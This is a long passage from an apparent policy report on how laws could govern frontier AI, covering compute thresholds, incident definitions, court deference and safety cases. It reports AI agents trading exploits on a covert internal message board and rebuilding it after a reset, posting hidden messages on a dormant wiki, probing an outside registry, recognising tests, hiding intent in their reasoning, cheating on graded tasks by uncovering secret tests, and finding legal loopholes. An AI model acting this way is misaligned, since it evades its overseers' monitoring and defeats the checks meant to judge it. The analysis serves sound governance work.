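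The government also had to learn enough to judge the industry's claims that it couldn't meet the limits. A 1969 court settlement barred carmakers from sharing emissions research, to stop them from jointly holding it back. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* argues that this left a gap in information. The EPA filled it with its own assessments and public hearings between 1972 and 1975. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst, which made it hard for American companies to argue that nobody could meet them.

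### What success depended on

Four conditions recur in these cases: officials could define the activity, few people or companies could carry it out, it needed something physical and scarce, and someone could measure the outcome.

| Case | Definable activity | Few actors | Physical bottleneck | Measurable outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-day limit | Yes | Yes | Donated embryos | Days in culture | Scientists stopped in time |
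| Nuclear secrecy | Mostly | At first | Uranium and plutonium | Partly | Slow spread, mostly for lack of material |
| Encryption exports | Poorly | No | None | Key length only | Knowledge spread, some products weakened |
| Stem-cell funding | Yes | No | Cell lines, in part | Yes | Several years' delay |
| Gain-of-function pauses | Disputed | Fairly | Secure laboratories | Hard to predict | Some projects stopped |
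| Car emissions | Yes | Yes | Car factories | Grams per mile | Late, then very large cuts |

Six cases are too few to prove that all four conditions are necessary, and each instrument depends on them differently. A ban needs a clear definition above all, because scientists who risk prison must know what is banned. Secret information leaks, so secrecy seems to need a physical bottleneck that stops people from using what has leaked. A forcing standard cannot work without a way to measure whether it has been met.

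### Banning AI that improves AI

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A government could turn this into a ban. Only a few companies do frontier research, so the ban would easily meet one of the conditions.

Defining the banned activity would be much harder. AI systems already share in the research at frontier developers, and no visible marker like the primitive streak in embryo research separates AI that helps with research from AI that improves AI. Human approval is a weak dividing line because, on Anthropic's scale of automation, a person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI and obey the ban by having employees approve the results. If the law instead capped the share of research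 that AI may lead, an inspector would have to grade how automated thousands of tasks were, which Anthropic had its own models do.

A ban aimed at the training run would be easier to enforce. The law could forbid runs above a compute threshold unless officials had approved both the run and AI's role in designing it. Belfield proposes that governments move from notification to this kind of approval, which regulators already require for some dangerous biological experiments and for rocket launches. He points out that a frontier run takes months and that each company does only one or two a year, so officials would have few cases to examine. To find undeclared runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with unreported work.

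Chips would give this ban a physical bottleneck. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have fewer manufacturers than any controlled type of nuclear equipment, each of which has between 6 and 59 worldwide. But AI agents could still run thousands of small experiments below the threshold, and developers could use many of the findings in their next approved run. The government would control when a developer could build a larger model, but not the research that improved it. If algorithms improved enough, developers might be able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the threshold.

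### Classifying algorithms

That possibility is the best argument for making algorithmic research secret. Every published method that saves computation lets more people do the same work with fewer chips, so secrecy would help preserve the chip bottleneck. Mark and Scher model their classification scheme on the Atomic Energy Act, but no existing statute gives an agency the power to run it. An order to suppress a paper would also be a prior restraint.

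AI research faces lower physical barriers than nuclear weapons development. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs plutonium, but a reader of a paper on training methods can often test the idea on rented chips the same afternoon. In this respect algorithmic research looks more like cryptography, and rivals rediscover its ideas just as quickly. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model with comparable results in mathematics and programming, along with a paper explaining its training method.

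The Atomic Energy Act could specify the research it restricted because few people study the design of atomic weapons except to make them. A better way to train neural networks, by contrast, may improve a translation program, a medical scanner and a frontier model. A law that made all such work secret from its creation would cover much of computer science. A list of forbidden techniques would be narrower but would soon be out of date. Mark and Scher calculate that an important federal rule can go through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 days of final review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

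Secrecy might still delay the spread of findings. Frontier developers already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, and the law could add security clearances and criminal penalties for leaks. A lead of a few months could be valuable if the government had a plan for using it. But classification would also keep findings from academics and outside testers, who have often discovered faults that developers missed. Classification makes most sense for a few specific results whose danger experts can already describe.

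### Paying for safety research

Governments could also try to push research forward. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI had already promised, in 2023, a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on alignment, or how to make future, much more capable AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The team broke up in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received that share.

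A statute could have given OpenAI's staff or a regulator something to enforce. It would cover few companies, and accountants can audit budgets and records of computer use. Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare a model's actions and the model learns to do what they prefer. They presented it partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. A company facing a one-third quota could truthfully relabel much of its ordinary product work as safety research.

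Tax authorities face a similar problem when companies claim research credits, and they manage it by publishing definitions and auditing claims. A quota would therefore probably increase safety research somewhat, though by less than the amount it specifies. A narrower duty, such as giving a named team a fixed amount of computing power and letting it publish its findings, would be harder to evade.

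### Why a law can't order a discovery

All of these duties require effort, such as hiring people, giving them computers and letting them work, and a court can tell whether a developer has done these things. A duty to solve alignment by 2030 would require a result. If every company failed, the court would have to decide whether they had been lazy or the problem had been too hard, and it could not tell from the failure alone. Nobody knows which steps would lead to the solution, so no one could point to a step that a company had wrongly left out.

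A government could threaten to close any developer that missed the deadline for a required safety discovery. That would amount to a ban until someone makes the discovery, which can be a coherent policy. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a similar prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A law like that could stop dangerous work without producing any safety technique, and someone would have to recognise the discovery before the ban could end.

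Congress used the Clean Air Act to demand emissions cuts that carmakers said they couldn't deliver, and it eventually got them. Supporters of stricter AI laws might cite this as a precedent, but Congress could specify the cuts in grams of pollutant per mile. Two laboratories running the same test on the same car would get nearly the same figure, so an inventor could prove that a new catalyst worked, and carmakers knew when they had done enough.

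Alignment has no such unit, and experts disagree even about how to measure what a model can do. A test can show that a model behaved as its developer intended in the cases tried, but not that it will do so in situations nobody thought of or when it is more capable. Developers have also reported that their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

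Volkswagen exploited the same gap by programming diesel cars to run their nitrogen oxide controls fully only under test conditions, as Johnson describes. Outside researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars with a gas analyser attached, which measured on the road the same emissions that the law limited in the laboratory. Researchers are still trying to develop a comparable way to measure whether an AI model is aligned. Until they have one that most of them trust, a developer could satisfy an "alignment standard" by training its models to pass the tests, and officials would have no independent way to find out.

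A law could set a narrower standard, such as a cap on the share of attempts to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon that succeed, tested with new attacks that independent testers design each year. Like the emission limits, this standard would let developers choose the method, and it might well force better safeguards. But it would measure only resistance to misuse, which is one part of what people want from an aligned system.

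Postponing a deadline could also be more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. When carmakers missed theirs, officials postponed it, and Americans breathed dirtier air for a few more years while engineers improved the catalyst. The court in 1973 could reasonably regard delay as the smaller risk. If a regulator postponed an alignment deadline, developers would keep using and selling models that had failed the standard. If the dangers are as great as the law's supporters fear, developers might not get a second chance to meet it.

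## Which development practices can be written into enforceable rules?

A legislature can require a developer to keep logs, secure its model's weights or report an accident, even though it can't require a discovery. Some of these practices make much better rules than others, and four questions help to identify which.

- **Can the law define the practice in advance?** A developer needs to know before it acts what would break the rule.
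- **Can an outsider observe it?** If only the company's own engineers can see whether it complied, the rule depends on their honesty.
- **Can a regulator attribute a breach to someone?** The theft of a model proves that something went wrong, but the developer may have been careless or the thief exceptionally good.
- **Will the definition survive technical change?** Limits on car exhaust lasted because a gram of carbon monoxide is the same whatever engine produces it. Few quantities in AI are that stable.

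The table applies these tests to seven practices. The ratings are judgements, and a well-drafted law could improve some of them.

| Practice | Definable | Observable | Attributable | Durable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying officials of a large training run | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Good, if officials can move the threshold |
| Securing model weights | Yes | By inspection | Mostly | Mostly | Good |
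| Reporting incidents | Partly | Seldom | Once known | Partly | Useful, but needs a better definition |
| Testing before release | Yes | In the records | Yes | Poorly | Good, if an agency picks the tests |
| Limiting internal use | Partly | Hardly | With logs | Partly | Weak, except for specific permissions |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Motive disputed | Yes | Good |
| Not training on written reasoning | Partly | In training records | With logs | Doubtful | Weak |

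### Why some practices do better than others

Securing model weights is the easiest technical practice to regulate. A law can require a developer to list everyone with access, encrypt stored copies and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. An inspector can check all three. Since a thief may beat good defences, the law should punish missing precautions whether or not anyone steals the model. A list of precautions becomes outdated as attackers improve. The law could instead require defences that would stop a particular kind of attacker, such as a well-funded criminal gang, but then someone has to judge whether a developer's defences meet that standard.

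A law can also require a developer to run a named test before release and keep the results. But tests lose their usefulness, as CORE-Bench did within fifteen months. A statute should therefore name the danger, such as help with biological weapons, and let an agency choose and replace the tests. It should also say where the developer may run them. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most demanding evaluations happen before a model reaches the market, so a rule covering only the model's fitness for sale would miss dangers that arise during testing.

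Limits on internal use are harder to enforce, because the same agent may run a test, do research and maintain a product in the same afternoon. Outsiders can see almost none of this, and sometimes the developer can't either. According to Küsters, OpenAI's agents turned an internal tool for distributing software into a shared message board, where they exchanged working exploits. After OpenAI discovered the board and reset it, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring system had caught none of this, and the activity came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. Annual inspections would be unlikely to do better. A narrower rule is more promising. It could forbid a developer to give an agent internet access, or permission to change its own monitoring, unless a named employee approves and the company logs the approval.

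Protection for whistleblowers should age best because it contains almost no technical terms. A ban on sacking an engineer for reporting a danger will mean the same thing however much the models change. The sacked engineer will also know about the breach and have a strong reason to complain. The usual dispute is about motive, since the employer can claim that it dismissed the engineer for poor work. The EU's whistleblower directive therefore requires the employer to prove that it had other grounds. The AI Office's whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports from engineers, contractors and compliance staff, and lets officials send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The channel makes every other practice in the table easier to observe, although in a small research team the details of a report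 may still identify its author.

A rule against training on a model's written reasoning would protect the text that developers read for signs of deception. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out and act on it anyway. Küsters reports that research has found this happens under strong enough training pressure. A legislature could forbid developers to use the reasoning text when they calculate the model's reward. That rule is fairly exact, but it would still allow indirect influences, because rewarding the final answer also changes the steps that lead to it, and the training data may contain reasoning by earlier models. Nobody could detect a breach from the finished model alone, so an inspector would have to read the training code and logs. The rule would also no longer serve its purpose if developers switched to models that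 don't reason in words.

Even full compliance would only keep the text informative. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently wrote that their actions were illegitimate, but a warning sign that appears across millions of transcripts produces too many false alarms to act on. The first usable evidence came from the company's infrastructure data.

### The compute threshold in numbers

Notifying officials of a large training run depends on a compute threshold. Engineers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 200 billion parameters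 and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is a fifth above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act therefore presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities that define systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider may still argue that the model's specific characteristics should exempt it (Carey 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). The provider could also have stayed just under the threshold, at 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, by stopping training at 8 trillion tokens, which would probably have made the model only slightly less capable.

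Suppose that better methods let developers reach the same capability with a third as much computation each year. An equally capable model would need 4 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two, less than a seventh of the threshold. That threefold annual gain is the low end of current estimates, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the same model would need only about 3 × 10²¹ operations after two years, roughly a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 400 after two years, so legislators can't sensibly write a timetable of future reductions into a statute.

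Developers are also using more computation to train their largest models, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to follow the most capable models of the day should raise it as developers use more computation. One that wants to know about every model able to help someone make a pathogen should lower it as methods improve. *The Closing Window* warns that this second policy has a limit, because governance based on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

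Distillation makes the threshold even less reliable. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the EU threshold, yet such models can keep much of the larger model's performance, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which would include some of the teacher's work, but it does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Adapting an existing model takes even less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, at typically less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training.

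Developers can also get more from a model by using more computation when it runs (inference). A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the 200-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it writes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, it uses 4 × 10¹⁷, a thousand times as much, and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, while its training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. None of the threshold laws the paper reviews attaches a duty to inference.

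*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This would describe the model better, but much of the inference compute depends on what customers do after release, and officials want notice before training ends. A more workable rule would keep the training-compute threshold for notification and require developers to test their models with a generous, stated amount of inference compute.

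The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept much of the criticism but argue that computation is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of a threshold. An imperfect threshold does little damage if it only decides who must notify a regulator, but much more if it exempts every model below it from all safety duties. The EU AI Act reduces that danger by letting the Commission designate individual models below the threshold.

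Frontier training runs are also becoming harder to observe, because developers can increasingly spread them across scattered hardware instead of using one enormous, conspicuous data centre. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) therefore recommends that governments also require owners to register computing clusters above a certain speed or memory size. Regulators could then compare what developers report with what the registered machines could have done.

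### What counts as a serious incident?

Incident reporting depends on defining an incident in words, and the EU AI Act's definition has several gaps. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

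This definition requires harm, so it can exclude a model that escapes its developer's control but causes no damage. In 2026 researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki, in about 18,000 posts. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. But misbehaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

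The Act also doesn't define "serious". In September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). If OpenAI's account is right, there may have been nothing serious to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed break-in might not qualify, because it led to none of the listed results. Press accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. TNW, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed one.

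Another gap is that the reporting duty in Article 55 concerns models, while the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems in Article 73, but expressly excluded Article 55. The dispute over whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models also affects reporting. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the duty, while Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it, so a later incident involving another developer's purely internal model is more likely to test whether the duty applies.

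A better definition would list events that engineers can recognise without estimating the damage. It could include a model entering a computer its developer had not authorised it to use, copying its own weights elsewhere or switching off its monitoring. Officials would receive more reports of trivial events, so a short form should be enough where nobody was hurt. The law could also require developers to report these events whether or not the model has been released. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

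A developer can't report an incident it fails to notice, however the rule defines one. Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. Reporting rules therefore also need to require developers to keep and review logs of what their agents do, which is much easier to inspect.

### Precise rules and broad principles

The compute threshold is a precise rule that a developer can apply by simple calculation. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is a broad principle, so a developer can't be sure it has complied until a regulator or court agrees.

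Companies can also design around a precise rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the computing power of its restricted A100 but a slower connection. Nvidia sold the A800 legally until American officials restricted it a year later by using a different measure.

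A principle is harder to evade, since a company that obeys the wording but defeats the purpose may still break it. Many countries' tax laws, for example, let officials disregard an arrangement that has no real purpose except avoiding tax. Similarly, a law on training runs could treat several smaller runs as one if a company split them up to stay under the threshold.

Precise rules also need more frequent revision. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, gives the example of the EU's 2000 directive on electronic money. New forms of payment such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, but legislators did not replace it until 2009. One remedy he discusses is technology-neutral drafting, which applies the same duty whatever technique a company uses. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act took this approach by regulating uses of AI. But ChatGPT had so many uses that it fitted the scheme badly, and legislators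 added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Principles need revising less often than detailed rules because they postpone the hard decisions. Carey argues that the EU AI Act does this by using the term "systemic risk", which he sees as a stand-in for uncertainty about what frontier models might do. He says the Act leaves companies to decide much of what the term means. A cautious developer may then spend heavily on precautions that nobody wanted, while a bolder one may do little and argue later that it was enough. Officials also need enough expertise to win that argument. Ritchie and colleagues nevertheless propose a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the United Kingdom.

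A legislature can write precise rules for some practices and broad principles for others. Precise rules suit notification, record-keeping and reporting deadlines, where developers mainly need to know what to do and a badly chosen cutoff causes limited harm. For security and the containment of dangerous tests, a principle works better because attackers and AI agents will find routes that no drafter listed.

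### AI models that find loopholes

The case for precise rules is weaker if AI makes loopholes easy to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes in 72 simulated sets of rules. For 32 of these, they took real regulations whose loopholes people had exploited and removed the amendments that later closed them. They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to get the best outcome under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Another AI model simulated the results of each plan and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

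The model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the historical loopholes. One set of rules concerned airline tickets, where a flight with a stop can cost less than a direct flight to that stop. The model proposed buying the longer journey and getting off early, with only hand luggage, since the airline would send checked bags to the final destination. It also advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the airline case. Making the simulated penalties up to twenty times heavier delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model found. When the researchers kept adding rules for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, later plans often complied with the new wording while still using the same underlying trick.

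Part of this result may come from memory, because the historical loopholes were public and the model had probably read about some of them. Sampling many answers from the untrained model already found 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes. In the 20 invented worlds, where memory should help less, sampling found 60.6 per cent of the loopholes the researchers had planted, while a model trained on those worlds found only 52.1 per cent. A model trained on the historical rules did better in the invented worlds than one trained on the invented rules. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models can find loopholes, but less consistent evidence that training for reward makes them good at it. Liu and colleagues also tested no leading commercial model, and they relied on an AI judge, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

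Real law is harder for models than a simulation. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) found leading models "generally mediocre" at devising tax strategies. None produced workable ones consistently, but one invented a strategy that the researchers believed was new. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably more capable.

Frontier developers would be especially able to use this ability because they have the best models before anyone else. Governments could use it too. Liu and colleagues suggest using models to look for loopholes in a draft law before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. An AI Office with access to a strong model could have asked it for ways to stay below the compute threshold, and the answers would probably have included distillation. But a developer can exploit a loophole the day it finds one, before a government can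 amend the law to close it.

### How slowly standards arrive

The technical detail of a law can take years to write, as it has for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators left much of the detail, such as on testing and record-keeping, to European standards bodies. The Commission ordered those standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but most were unfinished when it proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems that November.

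The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI inside products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months. If training efficiency only triples each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by more than a factor of four in that time.

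This is indirect evidence about frontier AI, because the Omnibus did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models. Those duties rely on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in under a year with comments from companies, academics and civil society. It was about two months late but appeared before the duties began in August 2025. A code can be finished faster than a standard because national standards bodies don't have to agree on it. However, the Commission did not publish its form for reporting serious incidents with these models until 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, three months after developers became legally bound to report them.

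Legislators can shorten the delay by fixing the duty in the statute and letting an agency change the numbers. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Even at the low estimate of efficiency gains, an equally capable model would need about 40 per cent less computation by the end of those six months.

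## Who decides whether a model is safe enough?

An agency that can update a compute threshold within six months still has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to use or sell. That decision requires a risk estimate, which is a finding about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It also requires risk acceptance, a choice about how much of that risk to bear in return for the model's benefits.

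Suppose testers agree that releasing a model adds one chance in 10,000 each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one death a year on average. One official might accept this risk because the model would help doctors save far more people. Another might refuse because the deaths would come all at once and the victims would have had no say. More testing would not settle this disagreement, because both officials believe the testers' estimate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published thresholds for industrial hazards, treating a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

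Technical experts have a strong claim to estimate a model's risk, but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk other people should accept. The two tasks are hard to separate in practice, because testers make cautious or generous assumptions long before anyone formally decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Referring to the state of science

Legislators can rarely write down how safe a new technology must be, so they often refer to whatever experts know at the time. The leading German ruling on such clauses is the Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm less than a mile from a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar wanted the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more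 concrete criteria for this kind of reactor.

The Constitutional Court described three kinds of clause, each stricter than the last. If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials only need to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. If it refers to the state of the art, it can require a safeguard before most practitioners have adopted it, but officials and judges find the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to scientific knowledge, so the operator must take the precautions scientists consider necessary and gets no licence if engineers can't yet build them.

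Frontier AI has few generally recognised rules for the first kind of clause to refer to. The second would require the best working safeguards that any developer has built. The third could bar every frontier model if scientists concluded that developers needed a reliable test for hidden aims, because nobody has one. A legislature that copied the nuclear wording into an AI statute might therefore ban frontier models without meaning to.

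The court upheld the clause, reasoning that rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and the protection of the public. It accepted that nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty, and left the executive to decide which remaining risks to accept. The more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability has to be. Parliament had to make the basic decision to permit nuclear energy, and might have to reconsider it if circumstances changed. Judges were not to replace the politicians' assessment with their own, because the law contains no criteria for such forecasts.

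The executive had the power to stop the Kalkar reactor. Builders finished it in the 1980s, but the state government would not license its operation, and it never ran. The EU has arguably made a comparable basic decision about frontier AI by regulating general-purpose models without requiring a licence, but the US Congress has not made such a decision.

### What American courts leave to agencies

American courts also give agencies room to judge uncertain science. The US Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak. The commission admitted that water might reach the waste after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. An appeals court rejected the assumption because it kept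 these uncertainties from ever affecting a decision on a power plant.

The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to none. It found that the commission had considered and disclosed the risks, and had balanced this optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones, such as that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The court added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

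A court's deference to an agency's prediction doesn't make the prediction correct, and the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its nuclear power plants. Courts also don't always defer to agencies, and in 1973 one did not accept the EPA's forecast about catalysts.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the courts' practice, dating from the *Chevron* case of 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The case concerned a question of law, whether a fisheries agency could make herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. Courts still owe significant deference to agencies' findings of fact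 and discretionary decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). In 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer to an agency's assessment of environmental effects.

Suppose Congress prohibited the release of any frontier model that an agency found to pose an unreasonable risk. Judges would decide for themselves whether a developer had released a model by giving it only to its own engineers. They would usually accept the agency's factual finding on whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen, if the evidence supported it. Congress would have left the agency to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate discretion in such terms.

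No US agency currently has the power to decide whether a model is safe enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can publish standards for AI but can't enforce them. Mark and Scher argue that any attempt to license frontier models would run into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for a rule of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a plan for power plant emissions. Mark and Scher also doubt that the emergency powers behind President Biden's 2023 order could support a licensing scheme, since Congress created them to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict a product.

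Even an agency with clear authority might be too slow. It would have to support each test with evidence, apply it consistently and explain why a model had failed, or a court could strike down the criteria as arbitrary. An important rule needs months of review, and the Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more companies identical questions. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. The agency would probably need this approval even though fewer than ten companies build frontier models, because federal regulations presume that a reporting duty in a general rule affects at least ten.

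An agency may issue a rule without public comment for "good cause". After the attacks of September 2001, aviation officials did this for a rule that let them take licences away from pilots considered a security risk, and a court accepted their use of the exemption. Another court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because it found that health officials had invoked good cause improperly. Congress could avoid such disputes by writing an exemption from public comment into an AI statute.

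### Where developers draw the line

In the EU, developers of the most capable models make the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. A developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, usually based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological risk, a model might reach one tier when it can guide a biology graduate through every step of making a known pathogen.

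The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It then compares the model with the tiers and may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take similar measures, and then assess the risk again. Two developers could follow this procedure honestly and accept quite different levels of risk. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to enforce.

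The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who decides. European standards bodies may make some of that judgement, because officials presume that a company following their published standards has met the Act's requirements. These bodies are private associations, and companies can afford to send experts to years of their meetings, while charities and trade unions often can't. They are well suited to deciding how to measure a system's error rate, but less so to deciding how many applicants it may wrongly reject. Public authorities keep some control, because the Commission can refuse to recognise a standard and the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it.

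Some governments require a safety case, in which the operator argues from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Mark and Scher's licensing scheme would require developers to make a safety case for a model's release before they began developing it.

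In a safety case for an AI research agent, the developer might claim that the agent will not break into an outside company's network. The developer could support this with the narrower claims that the agent can't get out of its isolated environment and that the monitoring system would stop it in time if it did. Security tests would be evidence for the first claim and staged escapes for the second. An assessor could then look for gaps, such as an untested internal tool that agents can use to pass messages, like the one OpenAI's agents found.

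A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer and needs no fixed list of tests. But someone still has to tell the developer how small the chance of a break-in must be, and people who write safety cases can start from the conclusion they want. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

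### One model and three measurements

A legislature could try to avoid these judgements by setting a numerical limit. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) is a good test of that idea. METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

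Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts a solution as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

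METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The 95 per cent intervals in the table show the statistical uncertainty of each estimate, and the last column applies a hypothetical law that would ban the release of any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

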